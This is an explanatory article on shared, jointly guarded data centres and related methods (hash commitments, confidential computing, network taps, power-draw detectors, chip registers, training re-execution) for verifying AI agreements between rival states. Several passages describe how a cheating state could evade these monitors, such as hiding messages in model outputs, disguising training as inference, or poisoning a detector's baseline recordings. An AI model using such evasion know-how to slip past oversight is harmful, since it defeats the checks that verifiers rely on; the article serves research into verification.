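# Mutually Trusted Data Centres for Verifying International AI Agreements

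## What a mutually trusted data centre is and what problem it addresses

A mutually trusted data centre is a computing facility that rival states inspect, guard and control together. Each side can put secret data into it, both know which tests run on that data, and only the agreed results come out. Researchers who study arms control for artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed them for states that want to prove they are keeping a promise about AI without revealing their models. The facilities are still proposals, although companies have tested some of the parts.

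In May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, as *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts. Suppose they also agreed that neither would release a model trained with more than a set amount of computing until it had passed tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. Each government would then have to show the other that it was complying. The simplest way would be to hand over the model, the code that trained it and the records of the training run, but neither would do it. A trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied, so an open inspection would give the rival what the two sides are competing over.

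### Why states want to check each other

A state that limits its AI development while a rival secretly carries on may end up weaker and no safer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND think tank, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore expect that agreements on AI could depend on verification, or checks that the parties follow the rules. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quote US Vice President JD Vance on the same worry: if America pauses, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?"

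Game theorists model the situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that each state scores 3 points for a year in which both hold back, 1 for a year in which both race, and 5 for a year in which it races while the other holds back. A state that cheats secretly gains 2 points a year until the other side finds out and races too. After that, it scores 2 points a year less than it would have by keeping the deal. A state therefore always gains from cheating that nobody can detect, but usually loses if the cheating is soon discovered. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses this model to argue that states need ways to detect a breach as well as punish it, and that fast detection can sustain a deal even among impatient players.

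States have agreed to arms control treaties both with and without verification. According to Harack and colleagues, they did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments are unlikely to dismiss secret violations of an AI agreement in the same way if they think a rival's AI could decide a war.

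The literature calls the party showing that it complies the Prover, and the party checking the Verifier. In the American-Chinese example, each state would be both. Cankaya (2026) makes worst-case assumptions about both roles in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft assumes that the Prover is a government working with all its companies to hide a breach, and that the Verifier is another government working with all its companies to steal the Prover's models, code and data while pretending only to check compliance.

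Verification involves a transparency-security trade-off, because information that would prove the Prover's compliance to the Verifier may also expose the Prover's secrets. Inspectors who come to a military base to look at nuclear weapons also learn what the base can do and where it is weak. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would learn about his security apparatus and use that knowledge to attack his regime. Harack and colleagues argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it goes beyond the question at issue, and how much the Verifier's spies already know. Engineers can reduce the amount of information that goes beyond the question. An inspection that produced only a yes or no might reveal none of the Prover's secrets.

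The Verifier has secrets too. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous biological information. And a Prover that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass the test, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*. So the checking has to hide each side's material from the other.

### Chips, training runs and fingerprints

Large AI models run on specialised chips. One chip is not enough to train even a medium-sized model, so operators wire many together. A pod holds dozens to hundreds of chips that work on related tasks (Nvidia makes a rack-sized machine with 72), and a cluster joins many chips into one large computer. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of chips running for several months.

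Verification proposals concentrate on chips because anyone can copy data and algorithms, while chips are physical objects, finite in number, and made in very few factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, says a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Satellites and power readings can show roughly how big a data centre is, but they don't show in any detail what its chips are computing, which is what a rule about training or testing would govern.

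Training creates a model. Chips process enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Fine-tuning is a later stage that shapes the model's behaviour more closely. Inference is the use of the model to do work, such as answering a question. An agreement could cover any of these, but a rule on training alone covers less than it used to, because newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing during inference.

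During training, developers periodically save the model's weights as checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure. Together with the code, data and settings, these checkpoints also form a record of the run, called a training transcript. A checker can use the transcript to repeat part of the run and see whether it produces the same result.

The Verifier needs to know that the transcript is the original and not something the Prover wrote later. The usual tool for this is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same string, even the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to work back from the string to the file.

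That makes a hash useful as a cryptographic commitment. Suppose the Prover writes down today that a training run used 40,000 chips, and sends the Verifier only the hash of that sentence. A year later the Prover reveals the sentence, and the Verifier hashes it and compares the two hashes. If the Prover had changed the figure to 4,000, the hashes would not match. The Verifier could try to work out the sentence early by hashing it with every plausible number until one matched, so the Prover adds a long random string before hashing and keeps it secret until the reveal. A commitment shows that a record has not changed since it was hashed, but not that it was true or complete at the time. Checking that requires somebody to monitor the chips.

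### Confidential computing and its limits

Testing a record without reading it requires another tool, confidential computing, which is a set of chip features that keep data private while the chip processes them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the chip runs, it encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. The chip also computes a hash of the software it is running and signs it, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An outsider who has the program's source code can work out what the hash should be and send in data only if the two match.

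The classic example has two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. They agree on a short program that takes their bank balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation, upload their balances and learn only which of them is richer. Trask and colleagues did something similar with an AI model and a set of test questions in place of the two balances. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from a private collection held by the benchmarking body MLCommons. The test ran on an Nvidia H100 chip, and neither side had to show its material to the other.

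Mutual secrecy already works between two organisations, but it depends on the company running the computer and the company that made the chip not colluding. In the pilot, Google owned the model and also ran the cloud, so the owners of the questions were relying on the chip makers to stay honest. Rival states would likewise have to trust chip makers that the other side's government may be able to influence. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but writes that if the United States or China tried hard to break it, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them".

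### The shared facility and its variants

A guarded building partly addresses that worry. If both sides have inspected the machines and watch them constantly, it is much harder for either to open up a chip or wire in a hidden device without the other noticing.

Harack and colleagues call such a building a "neutral mutually verified data center". A neutral institution controls it, perhaps a third state or an international body. The Prover and the Verifier both verify the facility and keep monitoring it, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. For sensitive audits, Harack and colleagues would also prefer a host country that is not strongly aligned with either side.

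In their scheme, the Prover's own data centre issues commitments while it works, and the Verifier keeps them. The Prover later brings the underlying records to the shared facility, where software that both sides have reviewed confirms that the records match the commitments and runs the Verifier's tests. Harack sees an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see, because both sides can check a program byte by byte to make sure it keeps only the result. This helps only if the machines run the program as written, which is why much of the work in this field concerns hardware and physical security.

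Proposals differ in how much the facility does and where it is located. In the most limited version, it only audits the records it receives. It needs enough chips to test those records, and its operators could disconnect it largely or entirely from outside networks because it does nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe a similar idea, "trusted clusters", which are small groups of machines that both sides can physically secure.

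A much larger facility could host the training as well as the auditing. The auditing machines would be next to the training machines, so the records would never have to leave the building. A state that quit the agreement would also risk losing the chips it had placed there, which would discourage it from leaving but might also make it less willing to sign.

The remaining option is an auditing room inside the Prover's own data centre. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form, and each side brings computers it trusts, so the two sides don't have to agree on a chip that both trust. *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 forum post explaining the design to newcomers, describes a sealed room that takes in model weights and user data and releases only a signed verdict. According to the post, many pieces of the proposal still need extensive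 work.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a shared facility grew out of attempts to verify AI through the computing it uses. When discussing hardware that could attest to what developers have done, the UN Scientific Advisory Board cites a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues on how developers could make claims that outsiders can check. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a complete system for checking compliance with rules on training. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. Developers would keep enough information to show inspectors which training run had produced the snapshot, and monitoring of the chip supply would prevent anyone from secretly stockpiling chips. The system was meant to keep models and data private.

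Surveys followed in 2024. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten methods, from satellite images and customs records to data centre inspections and chips that report unauthorised use, and warned that states may find on-site inspections intrusive. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful about access, arguing that physical inspection can often substitute for ideal technology that does not exist yet. A shared facility draws on both ideas by moving the most sensitive part of the checking to a site that both sides have agreed on. Some intrusion would remain, because under Harack and colleagues' scheme inspectors would still have to go through the Prover's own data centre and verify the hardware there.

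By the middle of 2025, the shared facility had become a central component of verification proposals. The UN brief listed neutral data centres, "jointly built and physically secured by parties", among its options. A month later, in July, Harack and colleagues made one a requirement of both their main technical schemes, and called its development, or the discovery that it is infeasible, "a major crux for the future of AI verification". Baker and colleagues, also writing in July, gave trusted clusters a smaller role. Three of their six layers of verification (whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work) rely on people rather than new hardware.

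It is unclear whether the hardware would work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Few people are working to narrow that range. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, and that they judged the community working on AI treaty verification in mainland China to be "essentially nonexistent". Verification does have Chinese advocates, though. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that verification has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, and that even strategic rivals will need to agree on how to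 test the most capable systems.

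## Recording what AI chips did, and accounting for all of them

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large model under the American-Chinese agreement imagined earlier, and its government brings the records to a shared facility. Software there can be used to test those records as thoroughly as both sides want, but not to find out whether the company also trained a second model on the same chips, or whether the army trained one on chips the Americans don't know about. The two sides therefore need other ways to make sure that the records are true and that none are missing.

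### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues split the task into four subgoals. In this example, the Americans would want to know that:

1. China did the declared work as it said. If it declares that certain code and data produced a model, they really did.
2. The declared work follows the rules. The model passed its test for dangerous biological knowledge, for instance.
3. The data centres that China has declared did no other large-scale work.
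4. China has no large, undeclared collection of AI chips.

A shared facility can check the declared work, but it can't search the rest of China for undeclared work. This gap matters because a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a verification scheme as only about as reliable as its weakest subgoal.

Baker and colleagues suggest six layers of verification, each of which could in principle meet all four subgoals on its own. Three are technical: security features in the AI chips, network taps (devices that copy the traffic on a data link), and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The layers also help protect each other. For example, a state would need engineers to tamper with chips, and one of them might reveal it. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round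 the technical layers until researchers have made much more progress on them.

### Recording work with the chip itself

The Prover's own chips can produce the record. Harack and colleagues base one of their two main schemes on confidential computing. Baker and colleagues outline a similar scheme that relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only if its basic software carries an approved signature.

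When the Prover loads a job onto the chips, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The approved software compares this declaration with what the job does, or logs enough information for someone to compare them later. The chip then signs a certificate containing hashes of the code, inputs and outputs, and the Verifier receives only this certificate.

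The software has to look inside the job because the Prover could mislabel weights or data, for example by disguising a forbidden model as a harmless output file to get it out of the cluster. Baker and colleagues list recognising disguised weights and data as an open problem.

The Prover might also throw away an awkward certificate. To guard against this, each chip could count its certificates in storage that the Prover can't rewrite. If a chip has issued 412 certificates and the Verifier holds 411, one is missing. Chips could also slow down or stop unless the Verifier confirms receiving their certificates. The Prover would find this hard to ignore, but it would also let the Verifier interfere with its rival's computers.

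Some existing chips could use a version of this scheme. Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced forms of confidential computing. Older chips often lack it, and a large job has to be secure across many chips. Harack and colleagues noted in 2025 that most AI hardware could not encrypt data on its fastest connections, although Nvidia's Blackwell generation was about to add this ability.

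The cost depends on whether the chips' existing features are good enough. If they are, states would mainly pay for software and inspections. Encryption would also slow computation, and Harack and colleagues think the slowdown could be substantial in certain circumstances. If the existing features aren't good enough, states may have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. New chips would also take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing.

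There are good reasons to doubt the existing features. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with software updates, but usually not those in the silicon of chips they have already sold. A state might also have planted a flaw at the factory. If the Prover can extract a chip's private key, it can sign a certificate for work that the chip never did, and the Verifier will see a valid signature.

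### Recording work from the network

A network tap doesn't rely on the AI chips. The two sides put a physical boundary around a group of chips, make sure only certain cables cross it, and record whatever passes along those cables. This works with both old and new chips, including chips whose makers the Verifier doesn't trust.

Cankaya and colleagues describe a device that would do this where a data centre connects to the outside world. A gateway decrypts each user's question, which then passes through the device on its way to the AI chips. The answer returns by the same route.

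The device has to stop the Prover from hiding messages in the traffic. Data travels in packets, and the sender can fill some fields in each packet's header more or less as it likes. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side controls. To produce them, each side's machine commits to a number, both machines then reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.

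The device hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, along a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the Prover a copy of what is sent, so the Prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the Verifier is getting nothing else. The Prover stores the full traffic for as long as the agreement requires. The Verifier can later pick some hashes and demand that the Prover take the corresponding traffic to a secure facility for checking.

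Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, and the storage to be a negligible share of a data centre's costs. They had not yet built the device when they published. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. This gap is less worrying because other engineers have already built hardware that rewrites packet headers at 100 gigabits a second.

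#### Why taps suit inference better than training

When a data centre runs inference, the heaviest traffic can stay inside each pod. Most of the output is text, sent as tokens (words or pieces of words). Cankaya and colleagues assume in their worst case that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and that each token takes up about 200 bytes once packaged for sending. A data centre with 200,000 chips would then send out 80 gigabytes a second, which is less than the 100 or so gigabytes a second that Baker and colleagues estimate a single tap between servers might have to handle.

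Training is much harder to record, because the chips repeatedly pool the adjustments they calculate for the model's weights. Each round of pooling can involve about as much data as the model itself. If the Verifier puts the boundary around the whole training cluster, it can record the data that goes in and the model that comes out, but not the steps in between. If it taps the connections inside, it has to handle all of the pooled data. At 100 gigabytes a second, the traffic from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the taps would have to process it immediately or save only a random sample.

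Taps closer to the chips would capture more, but the traffic there reaches terabytes a second. It also runs over proprietary connections, and the memory is often in the same package as the chip, so engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the world to add a tap. Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to record every exchange between chips in a pod and suggest recording what enters and leaves the pod instead.

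#### What a tap can miss

A tap at the edge of a data centre can't detect a secret job whose results stay inside. The Prover may also be able to send results out by hiding them in traffic that looks legitimate. Cankaya and colleagues think the biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Chips don't always produce the same answer when they repeat a calculation, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and the Prover could hide a message in them.

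They estimate that this would leak about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every chip runs at full capacity and the attacker controls all the answers. The leak would shrink towards zero if the calculations were exactly repeatable. DeepSeek has released software that makes them repeatable for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed.

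Very small leaks would be much harder to stop. A secret job might take thousands of chips several weeks and produce a conclusion only a few words long, which could get through even a very slow hidden channel. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other checks on what the chips are doing inside the boundary. Harack and colleagues suggest combining taps with confidential computing, because a cheat would then have to fool two systems that rely on different hardware.

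### Looking for unexplained computing

The Verifier can also check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done. This is called compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets the Verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over to breach the agreement.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and runs them for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, which is close to the figure for an H100. The Prover declares a training run that needed 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the Verifier assumes that the chips achieved 50% of their maximum, the number of chip-hours the run explains is:

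9 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 0.5) = 5 million

That leaves 2.2 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for 3,000 of the chips to have spent the month on something else. But the Prover's engineers may have been less skilled, and the chips may have achieved only 35% of their maximum. In that case the same run would explain 7.1 million chip-hours, and almost nothing would be missing. Baker and colleagues say that utilisation is commonly 50% for training but can range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. A Verifier that assumes too high a figure will accuse honest states of cheating, while one that assumes too low a figure will give dishonest states room to hide undeclared work.

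Even small errors matter in a large data centre. A 5% error in the accounts for 100,000 chips is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which counts as large-scale computing under Baker and colleagues' definition. They accept that methods like this make sense only where a fairly small share of undeclared computing is tolerable.

#### Reading the power supply

Power meters could narrow the range. A busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, so the Verifier could try to estimate the number of operations from the chip's power draw. But the relationship also depends on the type of calculation, how much data the chip moves, and even the weather. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta saw its throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing is consistent with a given power recording.

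A chip's pattern of power draw can also show what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was particularly easy to recognise when the chip updated the weights.

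They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector that they had hardened against such tricks caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, although it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. For the fourth, a light form of fine-tuning mixed with other work, it caught only 48% to 88% until they added a test for individual weight updates.

A Verifier can't prepare examples of every possible disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag anything else. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, with inference and idling as the permitted work. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scorable bursts of training, some only about five seconds long, among periods of inference. The detector caught every burst, typically within three seconds,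 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive, but they depend on the recordings the detector learns from. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. The Verifier would at least notice that something was wrong. It would be more serious if the operator secretly trained a model while the Verifier was making the recordings. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold could hide one disguised training run from the detector, without causing extra alarms on permitted work. The Verifier would therefore need another way to know what the chips were doing during the recordings.

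Kimpson also tested a single chip with a very small model, and did not let the operator adapt its disguises to the detector. Even if the method works on thousands of chips, it can show only that a chip is doing inference, not that it is running a model that has passed its safety tests. The Verifier would still need the hashes and the shared facility to check that.

Power recordings may be sensitive. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that very detailed readings from a chip can expose the data it is processing, even when the chip uses confidential computing. They suggest treating the readings like any other secret record and analysing them with software that releases only the result. Readings that combine many chips or longer periods reveal less but are less useful for spotting hidden work.

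#### Filling the memory

Another check relies on the fact that a model has to be in memory while a chip is running it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could send a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, and then ask for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a cluster secretly holding another large model wouldn't have space for both. The cluster would have to return the data quickly, because otherwise the Prover could keep it on a disk or another machine and fetch it when the Verifier asked.

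The method shows what was in memory at one moment, and filling the memory interrupts normal work, so it would be most useful alongside methods that run continuously. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to verify that a known data centre is not doing forbidden training. They argue that many of the available methods would be hard to secure against a determined cheat, and that repeating parts of the work requires computers that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

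### Finding undeclared chips

None of these methods helps with a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know about. One way to find such sites is by tracking chips. Baker and colleagues propose registering AI chips when they leave the factory. Until the owners destroy the chips, inspectors would check a random sample to see where they are and who owns them. Each chip would need an identity that is hard to fake, and cameras could help inspectors confirm that nobody had moved it. People with only a few chips might be exempt.

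A register would work best for chips that manufacturers have not yet sold. For chips already sold, governments would have to reconstruct years of sales and resales. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so a state that had kept even 1% of them off the register would have at least 15,000 unregistered chips.

Inspectors could look for the missing chips directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities, sometimes during construction, to make sure they contain no hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could do the same at data centres, and visit other suspicious buildings. Ordinary and infrared satellite images could help them decide where to look. A state might hide a data centre underground or underwater, but few companies have experience with underwater data centres, and any of their employees could reveal the secret.

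Large data centres also need a lot of electricity. A Verifier could compare the declared sites with what it knows about the Prover's power grid and look for unexplained demand. The Prover wouldn't want to share a detailed map of its grid, and the Verifier wouldn't want to reveal how much its spies already knew. Harack and colleagues suggest combining the two sets of information in the same kind of confidential test that a shared facility would run on AI models. The test would need careful design, because the Verifier could map the grid by asking a series of well-chosen questions.

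The remaining evidence comes from people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover should regularly send relevant employees to an office that the Verifier controls. If every visit were the same length, the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. A government could respond by giving the secret work to a small group of loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

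### How small a site should the rules cover?

Any agreement has to set how many chips a person or company can have before the rules apply. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a strict proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid more than about 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, at any unmonitored site. Larger collections would have to move to monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

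The limit supports the draft's rules on training, which ban runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the higher one. Someone operating a small unmonitored site could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would struggle to carry out a banned run without help.

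The obvious objection is that this is far too strict. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two standard servers. A university or medium-sized company with three servers would have to give up control of them, even if it only wanted to study proteins or predict the weather. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to thousands of chips so that it won't intrude on smaller activities. Harack and colleagues point out that exempting weaker hardware makes an agreement much easier to implement, but leaves a significant amount of AI work outside the rules.

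Scher and colleagues want a low limit because they aim to stop anyone from building an AI that surpasses humans at every mental task, which they believe could cause human extinction. Monitoring someone with three servers would be hard to justify under an agreement that only required safety tests on the largest models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan, and that advances in AI would make it less effective.

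The strongest reason for a low limit is decentralised training, in which chips at many sites work on the same model. Suppose a state connected 100 sites with 16 chips each. If the chips worked together as efficiently as chips in one building, they could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two weeks, even though every site was within the limit. Each site would use around 20 kilowatts, about as much as two or three electric cars charging at home, so satellites and grid records would probably not reveal it.

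In practice, the sites would lose some time exchanging data over slower connections, though it isn't clear how much. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume the loss will be minimal, and conclude that rules on AI development would have to cover small data centres too. Limiting each site also requires limiting the total number of chips one owner can connect, which is difficult to enforce without a register.

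Baker and colleagues think that registers of AI chips and whistleblowers could still work if developers spread their training across many small clusters. But the registers would be much less useful if developers could train large models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful gaming chips are already nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Baker and colleagues expect that such a large network would involve many accomplices who might reveal it, but the owners may not know what their devices are computing.

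## Checking the records inside a shared facility

Suppose monitoring has given the American government commitments that cover everything a Chinese company's chips did while training a new model. The government still knows almost nothing about the training, because the commitments are only hashes. It needs to check whether the company can produce records that match them, whether those records describe real training, and whether the model follows the rules. A shared facility is meant to let it check all this without seeing the records.

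### One audit from start to finish

The Verifier starts by choosing what to check. Say the company divided its training run into 1,000 segments, saved a checkpoint at the start and end of each, and sent the Americans commitments to all of them. The Americans then pick 100 segments at random. They must do this only after they hold all the commitments, because a company that knew the choice in advance could do those 100 honestly and make up the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a system that lets one scientist check another's training run, bases the choice on a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. Two governments could also generate the number together.

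The Americans can keep one hash instead of one for every segment, because *SciCheck* combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The company hashes each record, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 records. It sends the Americans only this last hash. To prove later that a record was in the set, it supplies the record and about ten other hashes, which are enough to recalculate the last one.

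The company then delivers the checkpoints, data and code for the chosen segments, encrypted so that nobody can read them in transit. The facility's machines decrypt the files, hash them and compare the hashes with the commitments. If they don't match, testing the files is pointless, and the two sides have to investigate.

If they do match, software that both governments have reviewed re-runs the chosen segments, checks for signs that the company made up its records, and runs the agreed safety tests on the finished model. Both governments receive the same results, which could be as short as a pass or fail for each test. Under Harack and colleagues' proposal, the facility then deletes the company's data in a way both sides can verify, perhaps with the same memory-filling test that can expose a hidden model.

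Harack and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the Prover's own data centre locks the finished model with keys from both sides. The company could not use its model until the Verifier was satisfied and released its key. The company would already have paid for the training, so it would want to resolve any problems quickly. But the Verifier could also withhold its key to delay a rival's most valuable model.

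### Re-running parts of the training

*OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, points out that a model's final behaviour does not by itself show that the developer followed the process it declared. An agreement might ban certain training data or limit the computing that goes into a model, and a company could break either rule and still produce a model that behaves well. Testing only the finished model would be much simpler than checking how it was trained, but it could miss these violations.

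The usual way to check the training process is re-execution. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a version called Proof-of-Learning. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them, so that a checker can replay some of the steps. Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs included a new variant. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), examines how a developer could prove which data it had used.

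To re-run a segment, the checker loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, feeds in the same data in the same order, and performs the same number of training steps. It then compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer recorded. *SciCheck* measures the gap between the two relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

relative error = distance between re-run and recorded weights ÷ distance moved during the segment

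If the weights moved by 100 units and the re-run ended 2 units away from the recorded result, the relative error would be 2%. The checker accepts the segment if the error is small enough.

Newer systems are designed to reduce the work or storage that checking requires. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a secure processor checks the training while it happens. It keeps a trusted copy of the model's state, secretly chooses which steps to recompute, and stops the training if the main chip's result is too far off. This avoids a huge archive of checkpoints, but the secure processor has to work alongside the training chips, so both governments would have to trust a device inside the Prover's data centre.

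*Training Witnesses* (2026) has the developer produce a running record of training that a checker can go through once. The record contains a compact fingerprint of each update to the weights. It can also include the model's leading predictions for each piece of training data. These could help reveal a false update that has the right fingerprint, because such an update would probably still change the model's performance. Checking the record takes much less work than repeating the whole run, but the work still grows in proportion to the length of the training.

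None of these methods is ready for an agreement between rival states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of how feasible such mechanisms are, classifies Proof-of-Learning and related methods as "requires R&D".

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a share *p* of the records are false, and the Verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on a genuine record, so the probability of finding at least one false record is:

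1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so as long as that total is large, 300 checks are as informative for a huge data centre as for a small one. This means that auditing inference takes little computing. The data centre from the previous section has 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If the average answer is 2,000 tokens long, it produces about 17 billion answers a day. Re-running 300 of them at the same speed would take one chip five minutes. Even if the checker had to repeat each answer together with 99 others that the chips processed at the same time, it would need only about eight chip-hours. A large model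 wouldn't fit on one chip, so the facility would need at least a pod, but the pod would be idle for most of the day.

Random checks are a good way to find out whether a state is secretly using a large share of its chips for something else, but they are much worse at finding rare violations, such as a few dangerous requests. If only 0.001% of the answers broke the rules, that would still be about 170,000 answers a day, and 300 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding one.

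Training is also harder to sample, because each check uses a noticeable share of the computing that went into the run. Suppose the Verifier re-runs 100 of the 1,000 segments, which takes a tenth of the original computing. If the company altered 20 segments, the Verifier has about an 88% chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 10% if the company altered only one. To raise that 10% to 95%, the Verifier would have to re-run 950 segments.

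Shorter segments would help in some cases. If the company saved ten times as many checkpoints, a stretch of false training that used to fill one segment would fill ten. Re-running a tenth of the segments would then have about a 65% chance of catching it, for the same amount of computing. But the company would have to store ten times as much data, and a brief false step would still fall within one segment.

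The amount of data is already a problem. A model with a trillion parameters (weights) might need 14 bytes for each: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy, and eight for running averages kept by the training software. A checkpoint would then take up 14 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints 14 petabytes. The 100 chosen segments need up to 200 checkpoints, one for each end. Sending all 200, or 2.8 petabytes, over a 100-gigabit link would take about 62 hours. *SciCheck* records only the weights at the end of each segment, without the running averages. If the company sent only the more precise copy of the weights for the end of each segment, the transfer would take about 40 hours.

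*SciCheck* also reduces storage by choosing segments after each pass through the training data, so that the developer can delete the rest. The parties to an agreement might not want those records deleted. Baker and colleagues point out that saved records could deter cheating even while the tests are unreliable, because a Prover would have to worry about better future tests. Deleting nine-tenths of the records would remove much of that threat.

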